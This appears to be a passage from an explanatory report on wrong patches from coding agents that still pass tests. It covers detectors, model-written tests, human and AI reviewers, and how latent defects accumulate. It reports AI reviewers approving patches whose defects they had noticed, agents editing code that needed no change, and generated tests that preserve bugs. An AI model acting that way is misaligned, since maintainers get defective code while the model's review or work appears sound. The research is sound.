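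Accuracy alone is also a poor measure when most patches are wrong, as in the PraPR set of 83 correct and 1,905 wrong patches. If *ComPass* kept its accuracy on this set and misjudged 12% of each kind, it would accept about 73 correct patches and about 229 wrong ones, so three quarters of the accepted patches would be wrong. A detector that rejected every patch would be right 96% of the time.

### Are detectors better than guessing?

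In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (March 2026), Williams, Avraam and colleagues tested six detectors that don't need the developers' fix. They used sets of patches with the same mix of correct and wrong patches that repair tools produce. One set contained 819 patches from ten older tools, 129 of them correct. The other contained 170 patches, 63 of them correct, from RepairLLaMA, a language model trained for repair. One detector crashed on about half of the first set, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

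The table shows three of the remaining five. *Invalidator* (2023) assesses a patch using invariants, which are conditions that hold whenever the program reaches a certain point. The naturalness detector measures how predictable the patched code is, since faulty code tends to look unusual. LLM4PatchCorrect uses a language model to classify the patch.

| Detector | Older tools: correct kept / wrong caught | Sum | RepairLLaMA: correct kept / wrong caught | Sum |
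|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Invalidator* | 92% / 35% | 127% | 89% / 12% | 101% |
| Naturalness | 54% / 49% | 103% | 79% / 23% | 102% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 45% / 87% | 132% | 37% / 77% | 114% |
| Random rejection | any | 100% | any | 100% |

On the older tools' patches, *Invalidator* and LLM4PatchCorrect clearly beat random rejection, though they had opposite weaknesses. On RepairLLaMA's patches, none of the five detectors was reliably better than chance at telling correct patches from wrong ones. The naturalness detector accepted most of these patches, perhaps because a language model's wrong code looks as natural as its correct code. *Invalidator* took three to five minutes per patch, while the others in the table took less than ten seconds.

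Williams and colleagues also compared the detectors with a developer who reads the plausible patches for a bug in random order. The older tools had produced a correct patch for 45 bugs. For each of these bugs, the researchers calculated how many patches the developer would have to read for a 95% chance of finding a correct one. Random reading did at least as well as the detectors on 71% to 96% of the bugs, depending on the detector. One reason is that most bugs had few patches, and for more than half of the bugs, reading at most three gives an 85% chance of finding a correct one. Another is that the two learned classifiers rejected every correct patch for 21 and 29 of the bugs, respectively.

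This comparison is unnecessarily harsh on the detectors because it assumes that the developer reads every wrong patch the detector let through before reaching a correct one. For example, one bug had 8 correct and 21 wrong patches, and *Invalidator* rejected none of the wrong ones. The comparison therefore counts 22 patches to read with *Invalidator*, but 8 with random reading and no detector. If *Invalidator* kept the correct patches, a developer could also read its list in random order and do just as well as without the detector. The error rates in the table are therefore better evidence than the count of bugs.

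Detectors helped most when a bug had many wrong patches. One bug had 47 wrong patches and one correct one. *Invalidator* rejected all 47 wrong patches, whereas someone reading the patches in random order would have to read 46 to have a 95% chance of finding the correct one.

### Tests that agents write

Coding agents can write tests from an issue for any project, without a reference. SWT-Bench, a 2024 benchmark for generated reproduction tests, provides an early measurement of how well such tests filter patches. Wu and colleagues report a precision of 47.8% and a recall of 20%. For every 100 patches that would have passed the benchmark's official tests, the filter kept 20, along with about 22 that would have failed.

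Models have improved a great deal since then, and Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested recent ones more thoroughly in *SWEPatchTest*. A generated test can fail on the buggy program, pass with the reference patch, and still accept wrong patches or reject other correct ones. The researchers therefore collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. About a third of the patches passed their task's official tests, and the researchers counted these as correct.

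GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests that reproduced the reference change in 59.29% of the tasks, but its tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one in only 9.21%. That score was the highest of the 12 agent setups compared. The requirement is strict because an average task has about 133 patches. A set of tests that classified each patch independently with 98% accuracy would classify all 133 correctly in only 7% of tasks.

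The averages per patch better show how the tests would work as a filter. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 85.91% of the wrong patches and accepted 66.76% of the correct ones. The two rates add up to 139% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 153% for Claude Opus 5, both well above the 100% expected from rejecting patches at random.

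In one task, the same test made both errors. Caddy, a web server, failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. It also required an error when the setting is empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch that counts as correct. The issue doesn't mention the order or the empty setting. A model that writes tests from an incomplete issue has to guess such details, as did whoever wrote the official tests.

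### What a filter costs

Suppose an agent has produced 100 plausible patches, of which 15 are wrong. The table applies the measured error rates of three filters to these patches. The rates for PATCH-SIM come from an evaluation in which it caught 56% of wrong patches and rejected 8% of developers' patches.

| Filter | Wrong patches removed | Wrong patches left | Correct patches discarded | Correct patches left | Wrong share of accepted patches |
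|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 0 | 85 | 15% |
| PATCH-SIM | 8 | 7 | 7 | 78 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5's tests | 13 | 2 | 28 | 57 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's tests | 13 | 2 | 42 | 43 | 3.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests catch slightly more wrong patches than Claude Opus 5's, but they also reject so many correct patches that a larger share of the remaining patches is wrong. About three quarters of the patches they reject are correct, so a rejection is weak evidence that a patch is wrong.

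Whether a filter is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Claude Opus 5's tests discard about 2.2 correct patches for every wrong one they remove. If nobody rechecks the rejected patches, the filter is worth using only when accepting a wrong patch does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as losing a correct one. That is likely for code that handles passwords, but less likely for the wording of a menu.

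A real filter would probably catch fewer wrong patches than the table suggests. Lu and colleagues measured the generated tests on wrong patches that fail the official tests, whereas the 15 in the example have already passed a project's tests and are probably harder to catch. The share of correct patches discarded is uncertain too, because some patches counted as correct for passing the official tests may be wrong and rightly rejected. Lu and colleagues also left out tasks whose bugs were easy for models to reproduce, so the tests might do better on a typical mix of issues.

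### Revising a doubtful patch

A filter wastes less good work if the agent can revise a doubtful patch instead of discarding it. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RETRACE that takes this approach. After the agent writes a patch, a language model receives the patch and notes on the surrounding code, but not the issue. It describes the problem that the patch appears to solve, then compares this description with the real issue. Separately, without the finished patch, the model reconstructs the reasoning that led from the issue to the planned fix. If the description doesn't match the issue, or the patch doesn't carry out the plan, the agent receives instructions for a revision.

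RETRACE withholds the issue to keep the model from reading the intended fix into the code. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised the number of resolved tasks from 281 to 316 of 500 with GPT-5 mini, and from 379 to 397 with MiniMax M2.5. When the same models instead reviewed their patches against the issue, the totals fell slightly below the original ones, to 274 and 370. Li and colleagues ran each setup only once, so part of these differences may be due to chance, especially the gain of 18 tasks.

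The experiment doesn't measure how well RETRACE detects overfitting patches. Li and colleagues do not report how many wrong patches it flagged or how many correct ones it sent back for revision. They also count a task as resolved when the patch passes the benchmark's tests, so some of the additional 35 and 18 patches may be overfitting. The same model writes the patch, describes it and compares the descriptions, so it can repeat a misunderstanding at every step.

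## Do human and AI reviewers catch what tests miss?

Reviewers catch some of the wrong patches that pass the tests, but they miss many. Maintainers reject about half of the agent-written patches that pass SWE-bench's tests, partly for faulty behaviour and partly for style. AI reviewers reject few correct patches, but the best one in a November 2026 comparison accepted 45% of the wrong ones.

### Maintainers and passing patches

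Open-source projects normally merge a patch only after a maintainer has approved it. A March 2026 study compared this standard with SWE-bench's automatic grading. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 agent-written patches. These three Python projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

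The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would real contributions. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for each rejection. The researchers did not tell them who had written each patch. The projects' usual automatic checks do not run on such old versions of the code, so the researchers told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automatic grader and asked them to overlook missing tests.

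Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so the maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously merged. They accepted only 68%, but rated about 85% as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned small points.

The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent about agents' patches as about human ones. The adjusted gap would be too large if maintainers recognized some of the human patches as ones their project had merged, which the researchers could not rule out.

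The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences between projects may reflect how strict each reviewer was.

#### Faults and style

The maintainers could reject a patch for not fixing the issue properly, for breaking other code, or for poor quality. Only the first two faults make a patch overfitting. A patch that is wordy or ignores the project's conventions may still behave correctly, so the 24-point gap does not measure how many accepted patches are wrong. The audits described earlier found that share to be roughly 10% to 20% for similar agents on well-tested Python projects. Maintainers rejected about half of the passing patches even after the adjustment, so quality probably explains much of the gap.

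The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model's patches had failed the tests, Opus 4's failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5's patches were clearly weaker on quality than those of the Claude models.

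Counting rejections for functional faults may also miss some overfitting patches, because the maintainers could not run the tests and a fault like the one in CodeStory's `Point2D` patch is easy to overlook when reading the code.

For the main result, the researchers assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. They checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample was small and not random, but the check suggests that overly strict tests did not distort the comparison much.

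Each model had one attempt at a task, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. The researchers therefore do not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches, and they expect that better prompts would solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. Maintainers' scores seemed to improve about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this trend is weak. The difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

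### How often reviewers agree

The maintainers accepted 68% of human patches, which raises the question of how reliable one person's verdict is. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) had 35 professional developers judge 189 Java patches from eight early repair tools, including GenProg, Kali and Nopol. Five developers judged whether each patch was equivalent in meaning to the original developers' fix. They could see that fix, the source code and the failing tests, and could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

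All five judges agreed on 118 of the 189 patches (62%), calling 95 wrong and 23 correct. On another 37 patches, some judges answered "I don't know" and the rest agreed. The remaining 34 patches were considered correct by some judges and wrong by others. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.69 between pairs of judges.

The judges reached a majority verdict on 187 patches, calling 152 wrong and 35 correct. Of the 152 wrong patches, 20 received at least one approval, and 12 of the 35 correct ones received at least one rejection. A single reviewer will therefore sometimes reach a different verdict from a panel.

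Some of the disagreement came from judges overlooking something. Le and colleagues asked 11 judges who had differed from the majority to look at their patch again, without telling them they had been in the minority. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer. The other three kept their answers, one of them because of a small difference between the patches that other reviewers might ignore.

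Agreement among the judges does not prove that they were right, but tests gave some support. Two test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, exposed faults in 51 patches, all of which the majority of judges had called wrong. The generators found no faults in the other 101 patches that the majority rejected. The majority also rejected 10 of 43 patches that the researchers who originally labelled them, most of whom had built some of the tools, had called correct.

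Agreement was higher in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), where 27 undergraduates judged 174 patches that the tools' developers had already labelled correct. All participants agreed on 153 patches (88%), rejecting only two of them. The developers' earlier screening probably made most of the patches easy to approve.

In both studies, the judges could compare each patch with a known fix, which someone reviewing a patch for a new bug cannot do. The rates of agreement are therefore probably higher than in ordinary code review. Wu and colleagues recommend that evaluations report reviewers' disagreements and keep uncertain cases as a separate category, since a single final label hides both.

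### AI reviewers

Agents now write code faster than people can read it, so some teams have another model review each patch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All 90 pass the SWE-bench Verified tests, but the researchers labelled 55 wrong and 35 correct, based on the stricter *SWE-ABS* tests and a later check of every label.

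Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering, for a total of 810 reviews. The reviewer received the issue text and the repository with the patch applied, and it could run commands and write its own tests. It had no internet access and could not see the developers' fix or the tests used for labelling. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, so style did not affect the verdicts.

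| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Correct kept plus wrong caught | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 127% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 147% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 149% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 129% | 2.3 cents |
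| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 131% | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 142% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 116% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 116% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 138% | 0.8 cents |

Every setting did better than the 100% expected from rejecting patches at random. The reviewers also rejected a much smaller share of correct patches than the model-written tests in the previous section, which rejected a third to a half of them. But even at high effort, the reviewers accepted about half of the wrong patches. By the *SWE-ABS* tests, about one in six passing Django patches is wrong. At that rate, review by Opus at high effort would cut the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 16.7% to 8.8%.

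More effort helped all three models, though for Sonnet the improvement fell just short of statistical significance in the main test. Opus improved mostly between low and medium effort, and caught only one more wrong patch at high effort than at medium. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without producing any reasoning, and 6 of them were wrong.

#### Reviews that noticed the defect and passed the patch

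Reviewers sometimes notice a fault and approve the patch anyway. Shen and colleagues had language models compare the text of each review with the known defect. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect, another 64 described part of it, and 106 raised no concern. A person who reads the comments as well as the verdict would therefore learn of many of these faults.

The reviewer may have had good reason to accept some of these patches, because the *SWE-ABS* tests can require more than the issue asks for. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether the issue required the tested behaviour for each of the 55 wrong patches. It found that the issue clearly required it for only 6 and did not require it for 32, while most of the others were unclear. When Opus reviewed the patches at high effort, it accepted 1 of the 6 and 17 of the 32.

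Without those 32 patches, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the remaining 23 wrong ones (35%), but 23 patches are too few to show that more effort helps. No person checked these judgments, and the judge was one of the models being tested. If the judgments are roughly right, the *SWE-ABS* estimate that 19.8% of accepted patches are wrong is also too high for anyone who only wants the issue resolved.

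#### Rejections of correct patches

The nine settings together produced 27 rejections of correct patches, out of 315 reviews of such patches. Most of these reviews pointed to a real problem:

| What the rejecting review claimed | Reviews |
|---|---|
| A real defect that the developers' fix also has | 18 |
| A real defect outside what the issue asks for | 5 |
| A real defect within the issue | 1 |
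| A defect that does not exist | 1 |
| Could not be verified | 2 |

The 18 reviews in the top row count as errors because the researchers treated a patch as correct if it behaved like the developers' fix. A maintainer might still have found their warnings useful. As before, language models made these classifications without a human check.

#### Remembering the fix

Opus had probably seen many of the developers' fixes in training. For 38 of 67 issues, it reproduced every line of the fix that was not already in the issue text, given only that text. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it had fully memorized, compared with 31% for issues whose fix it had only partly memorized. It may have approved patches because they resembled the memorized fix, but the issues with fully memorized fixes may also have been harder to review.

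The study covers one project and one family of models, and the researchers registered their plan in advance only for Opus. They corrected 11 labels after collecting the reviews, but their main conclusions are the same with the original labels. Two of the three authors help develop a product that uses an AI reviewer to approve code.

#### Short programs

On short exercises, AI reviewers tend to be too strict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy ones but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). In 168 reviews, the agent ran only its own replacement for the program, and it rejected the original every time. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models often judge correct code to be faulty, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

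Bugs in a short function are probably easier to see than those in the Django patches, which had already passed the project's tests. So a reviewer's performance on short exercises is a poor guide to how many wrong patches it will accept in a large repository.

### Does a second model add independent evidence?

A second reviewer is most useful if its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. In the Django study, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their mistakes were independent, they would have accepted about 13 of the same patches (26 × 28 / 55), but they accepted 21 of the same patches. Adding Haiku's review to Opus's would therefore catch only 5 more wrong patches, instead of about 13. A second review by Opus adds even less, because Opus gave the same verdict both times on all 20 patches it reviewed twice at high effort.

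Some of this overlap may come from faults that are hard for any reviewer to find. If so, a model from another company would miss many of them too. The study cannot settle this because all three reviewers are Claude models.

#### Reviewers from another model family

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 open-weight models that checked answers to questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Checking helped most when the answer came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family. The questions did not include programming, and the largest models had 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's coding agents.

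In code review, the reviewer's ability can matter more than its independence from the code's author. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's solutions to 116 competitive programming problems. The reviewer could not run code and had to submit either the original program or a revised version. The table shows how many of the submitted programs passed hidden tests.

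| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13 when it reviewed them, so a different model is not always the better reviewer. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs fixed 26 and broke 5, but GPT-5.5 also improved its own programs, fixing 21 and breaking 6. No combination did better than Claude working alone. The set-up may have encouraged harmful rewrites, because the reviewer always had to write out a program and could not just reject one. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether any change is necessary.

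*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews by the same model with pairs by different models. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts under review, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (43%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%). However, on the 29 items where all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors, almost as many as the mixed pair's 82. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it came from another company.

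The models tended to notice different errors. On average, about 52% of the errors found in either of two Claude reviews appeared in both. The overlap was 37% to 46% when one review came from Claude and the other from GPT-5.4 or a small Gemini model. This is modest evidence, because a script matched the reviews to the planted errors and nobody checked its matches. On the programs alone, Claude's reviews scored slightly better overall than GPT-5.4's, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

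#### Shared mistakes across companies

Experiments on writing programs provide indirect evidence about reviewing, because they show how often different models make the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs on a million random inputs. Agents using models from several companies had written the programs from one specification, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

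Having three programs vote on each output still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied such voting using 12 models and 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement in reliability that would be possible if the programs failed independently. Groups whose programs all came from the same model achieved less than 30%.

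If two AI reviewers are about equally capable, the one from a different family than the model that wrote the patch is therefore likely to add more evidence. An ambiguous issue can still mislead models from both families.

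## How can wrong patches add up over many maintenance cycles?

Wrong patches add up when a project accepts them faster than later work removes them. In a maintenance cycle, a project receives requests, changes the code, then checks and accepts the changes. An accepted wrong patch leaves a latent defect, a fault that no current test or user has exposed. How many defects accumulate depends on how many enter in each cycle and how long each one lasts.

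### How a wrong patch stays in the code

A defect can survive because nobody uses the code it affects. For example, CodeStory's patch for `Point2D` matters only when someone creates a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off.

A wrong patch can also remove the symptom that would have led someone to the cause. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a patch that the model Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote for Django. Programs often hold output back for a moment, and calling `flush()` sends it immediately, but Django's wrapper for command output ignored that call. The patch didn't fix this and instead made every `write()` send its output immediately. Messages now appear on time, so users have little reason to report that `flush()` still does nothing. The patch passes the official test, which writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again and checks only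 that a flush happened at some point. The patch also crashes on output objects that can write but not flush, which worked before. This is a single case, so it doesn't indicate how common such patches are.

Later code may rely on a defect. In *An empirical study on downstream workarounds for cross-project bugs*, Ding, Ma and colleagues describe how developers commonly write temporary workarounds for bugs in other projects their code depends on. If a workaround assumes the faulty behaviour, a proper fix in the other project can break the workaround.

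New tests can also record the faulty behaviour as correct. A developer who later fixes the bug sees a test fail and has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

### An example over three cycles

In this made-up example, a program averages temperature readings that arrive as text. It crashes when a sensor sends an empty reading. In the first cycle, an agent stops the crash by treating an empty reading as zero:

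```python
def read_temp(text):
    if text == "":
        return 0.0            # added in cycle 1
    return float(text)

def average(texts):
    temps = [read_temp(t) for t in texts]
    return sum(temps) / len(temps)
```

The reproduction test checks only that `average` no longer crashes, so the patch passes. A correct patch would leave empty readings out of the average.

In the second cycle, a user asks for a count of missing readings. The agent notices that `read_temp` returns 0.0 for them and uses this:

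```python
def count_missing(texts):
    return sum(read_temp(t) == 0.0 for t in texts)
```

The new function works in summer, but it counts a real reading of 0 degrees as missing. In the third cycle, someone asks for more tests, and the agent runs the program to get the expected values:

```python
def test_average_with_gap():
    assert average(["20", "", "22"]) == 14.0
```

The right answer is 21. Suppose a developer later makes `read_temp` return `None` for an empty reading and makes `average` skip it. The average is now right, but the test fails, and `count_missing` reports no missing readings. The fix would have taken one line in the first cycle, but now it requires changes to two functions and a test. An agent that relies on the tests might undo the fix.

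### Generated tests that preserve bugs

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often generated tests preserve a bug in this way. They took 145 merged pull requests from three Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and made small artificial changes to the code, such as swapping an operator or a constant. They kept the faulty versions that passed the project's own tests but that a language model could expose when given the correct code for comparison.

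Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then wrote a test for each faulty version without access to the correct one. It could revise the test over up to six turns until the test passed and covered the lines that the pull request had changed. Charoosaei and colleagues ran each final test on both versions:

| What the test does | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
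| Preserves the fault | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Exposes the fault | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Misses the fault | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

One artificial fault in SciPy inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test passes only if the call raises that error.

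Test generators usually keep only tests that pass on the existing code. Such a tool would discard every test in the second row, which the researchers kept only for measurement. Of the tests it would keep, about 11% to 29% preserve the fault, depending on the library. This selection rule therefore contributes to the problem, and a tool could do better by reporting a failing test as a possible bug instead of discarding it.

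The researchers also followed 2,480 fault-preserving tests through later pull requests, applying the same fault to each later version of the code. By the end, after a median of four to nine months, 83% to 91% of the tests still preserved their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The high survival rate is expected because an unchanged test usually gives the same result on the same fault, and nobody in the simulation was trying to repair anything. The results from the projects' own tests are more informative. Those tests would have caught the fault at some later point in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

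Artificial faults may differ from the faults agents make, and a stronger model might write better tests. But an earlier study of 24 Java repositories, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), also found that the assertions language models write mainly capture what a program does rather than what it should do.

### How agents treat earlier fixes

Agents can also change code that needs no repair. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduced FixedBench, a benchmark built from 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The researchers applied the developers' fix to the code, then gave agents the original issue as though the bug were still there. Such stale requests are common. The paper cites a finding that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of a project's bug reports.

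The correct response was to leave the program unchanged, although agents could add tests or documentation without penalty. The five models tested edited the program in 35% to 65% of cases. Agents made some of these edits after recognizing that the bug was gone. When told to reproduce the bug first and then fix it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized that the bug was gone in 79.5% of cases but left the program unchanged in only 65.5%.

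Agents made fewer needless edits when the instructions told them to make no changes if they could not reproduce the bug. The rate fell from 35% to 19.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 39.5% to 11.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Each needless edit could introduce a defect, but these rates don't show how many did, because FixedBench counts every edit to the program as a failure, including harmless ones.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of accumulated wrong patches. For each of 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a wrong patch from GPT-5 nano, a weak model, and then asked stronger agents to resolve the same issue.

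| | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved, starting from the original buggy code | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Resolved, starting from the wrong patch | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| Left the wrong patch unchanged | 70.7% | 77.3% |

When a wrong patch was already in place, the agents succeeded about a third to a fifth as often, mostly because they made no change. They could see the project's history, so they may have mistaken the latest commit for a finished fix. The instruction that had reduced needless edits lowered the resolved shares further, to 6.0% and 2.9%. These wrong patches fail the benchmark's tests, which the agents did not have. A patch that passes those tests would probably be even harder to recognize as wrong.

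### A simple model of the stock

A little arithmetic shows how these pieces fit together. The model below is an illustration with chosen numbers, not a forecast for any project.

Suppose a project accepts *m* patches per cycle, and a share *q* of them is wrong. Each wrong patch adds one latent defect. In each cycle, every latent defect already in the code has a chance *h* that someone finds it and truly fixes it. If the stock is *S* at the start of a cycle, the stock at the end is, on average,

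*S* + *mq* − *hS*

The stock stops growing when the defects removed, *hS*, equal the defects added, *mq*. It therefore tends towards

*mq* / *h*

With 50 patches per cycle, a 10% wrong-acceptance share and a 5% chance of removal, 5 new defects enter per cycle and the ceiling is 100. Starting from a clean codebase, the stock grows quickly at first and then levels off:

| Completed cycles | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
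|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent defects | 5 | 40 | 64 | 92 | 99 |

*q* is in the range that audits found for agents on well-tested Python projects. *h* is a guess, and the result depends on it just as much. If the chance of removal were 1% per cycle, the ceiling would be 500.

A team can't tell how large the stock of hidden defects is from the number of bugs it fixes. Once the stock has levelled off, the team fixes 5 defects per cycle because 5 new ones enter, whether the ceiling is 100 or 500.

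If 10% of accepted patches are wrong, even a short series of patches will usually contain a mistake. Assuming the errors are independent, the chance that 20 patches are all correct is 0.9^20, or about 12%. For 50 patches it is about 0.5%. If only 2% of accepted patches are wrong, the chance for 20 patches rises to about 67%.

### When repairs create defects

So far, the model assumes that removing a latent defect never creates another. Suppose instead that each removal creates *g* new defects on average, in addition to those from the *m* ordinary patches. Each removal then reduces the stock by only 1 − *g*, and the ceiling becomes

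*mq* / (*h*(1 − *g*))

| New defects per removal (*g*) | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 111 |
| 0.25 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | None |

At *g* = 1, repairs make no difference to the total, so the stock grows by 5 every cycle. Above 1, it grows faster and faster, because a larger stock leads to more repairs and each repair adds more defects than it removes on average. But if only one repair in ten adds a defect, the ceiling rises by just 11%.

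#### Reliability models with imperfect debugging

Engineers studied this problem long before coding agents existed. Early models of software reliability assumed that a program starts with a fixed number of errors and that debugging only removes them. In *Effect of Manpower Deployment and Bug Generation on Software Error Models*, Shooman and Natarajan (1977) dropped this assumption because program managers told them that debugging always creates some errors. A programmer may misdiagnose the fault, fix it in only one place, make a typing mistake, or fix it properly but break something else.

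In their simplest version, debugging creates *a* errors for each one it corrects. If programmers correct errors at the rate *r*, the number of remaining errors changes at the rate

(*a* − 1)*r*

The number falls if *a* is below 1 and grows if *a* is above 1. The threshold is the same as for *g*, but here there is no steady inflow from ordinary patches.

Shooman and Natarajan also considered a case in which errors make the program harder to repair. Each change can interact with the errors already present, so a repair introduces more new errors when the program already has more of them. A program that starts with few errors therefore improves, while one that starts with many gets worse under the same debugging process. The first version of this model could predict a negative number of errors, so they changed its assumption about how fast programmers correct errors.

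The stock model behaves similarly if *g* rises with the stock. Suppose *g* is *S*/500, so a codebase with 50 latent defects gains 0.1 new defects for each one removed, and a codebase with 250 gains 0.5. With the other numbers unchanged, a project that starts with fewer than about 362 latent defects settles at about 138, while one that starts with more keeps accumulating them. The number 500 is invented, but the example shows why the same agents could be safe on a clean codebase and harmful on a neglected one.

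Later models describe the same process in different ways. Kremer (1983), in *Birth-Death and Bug Counting*, treats faults like a population, with random births when debugging introduces them and deaths when it removes them. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) lists several formulas for imperfect debugging, two of which correspond closely to the outcomes above. One of these, the second Yamada model, starts with *a* faults and adds new ones at a constant rate *αa*, while programmers find each remaining fault at the rate *b*. By time *t*, they have found

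*a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))(1 − *α*/*b*) + *αat*

faults on average. The total so far is *a*(1 + *αt*), and subtracting the faults found leaves

*αa*/*b* + *a*(1 − *α*/*b*)e^(−*bt*)

The second term shrinks to zero over time, so the number of remaining faults approaches *αa*/*b*, which is the inflow divided by the removal rate, like *mq*/*h*. In the first Yamada model, the total number of faults grows exponentially instead, and the number remaining grows without limit.

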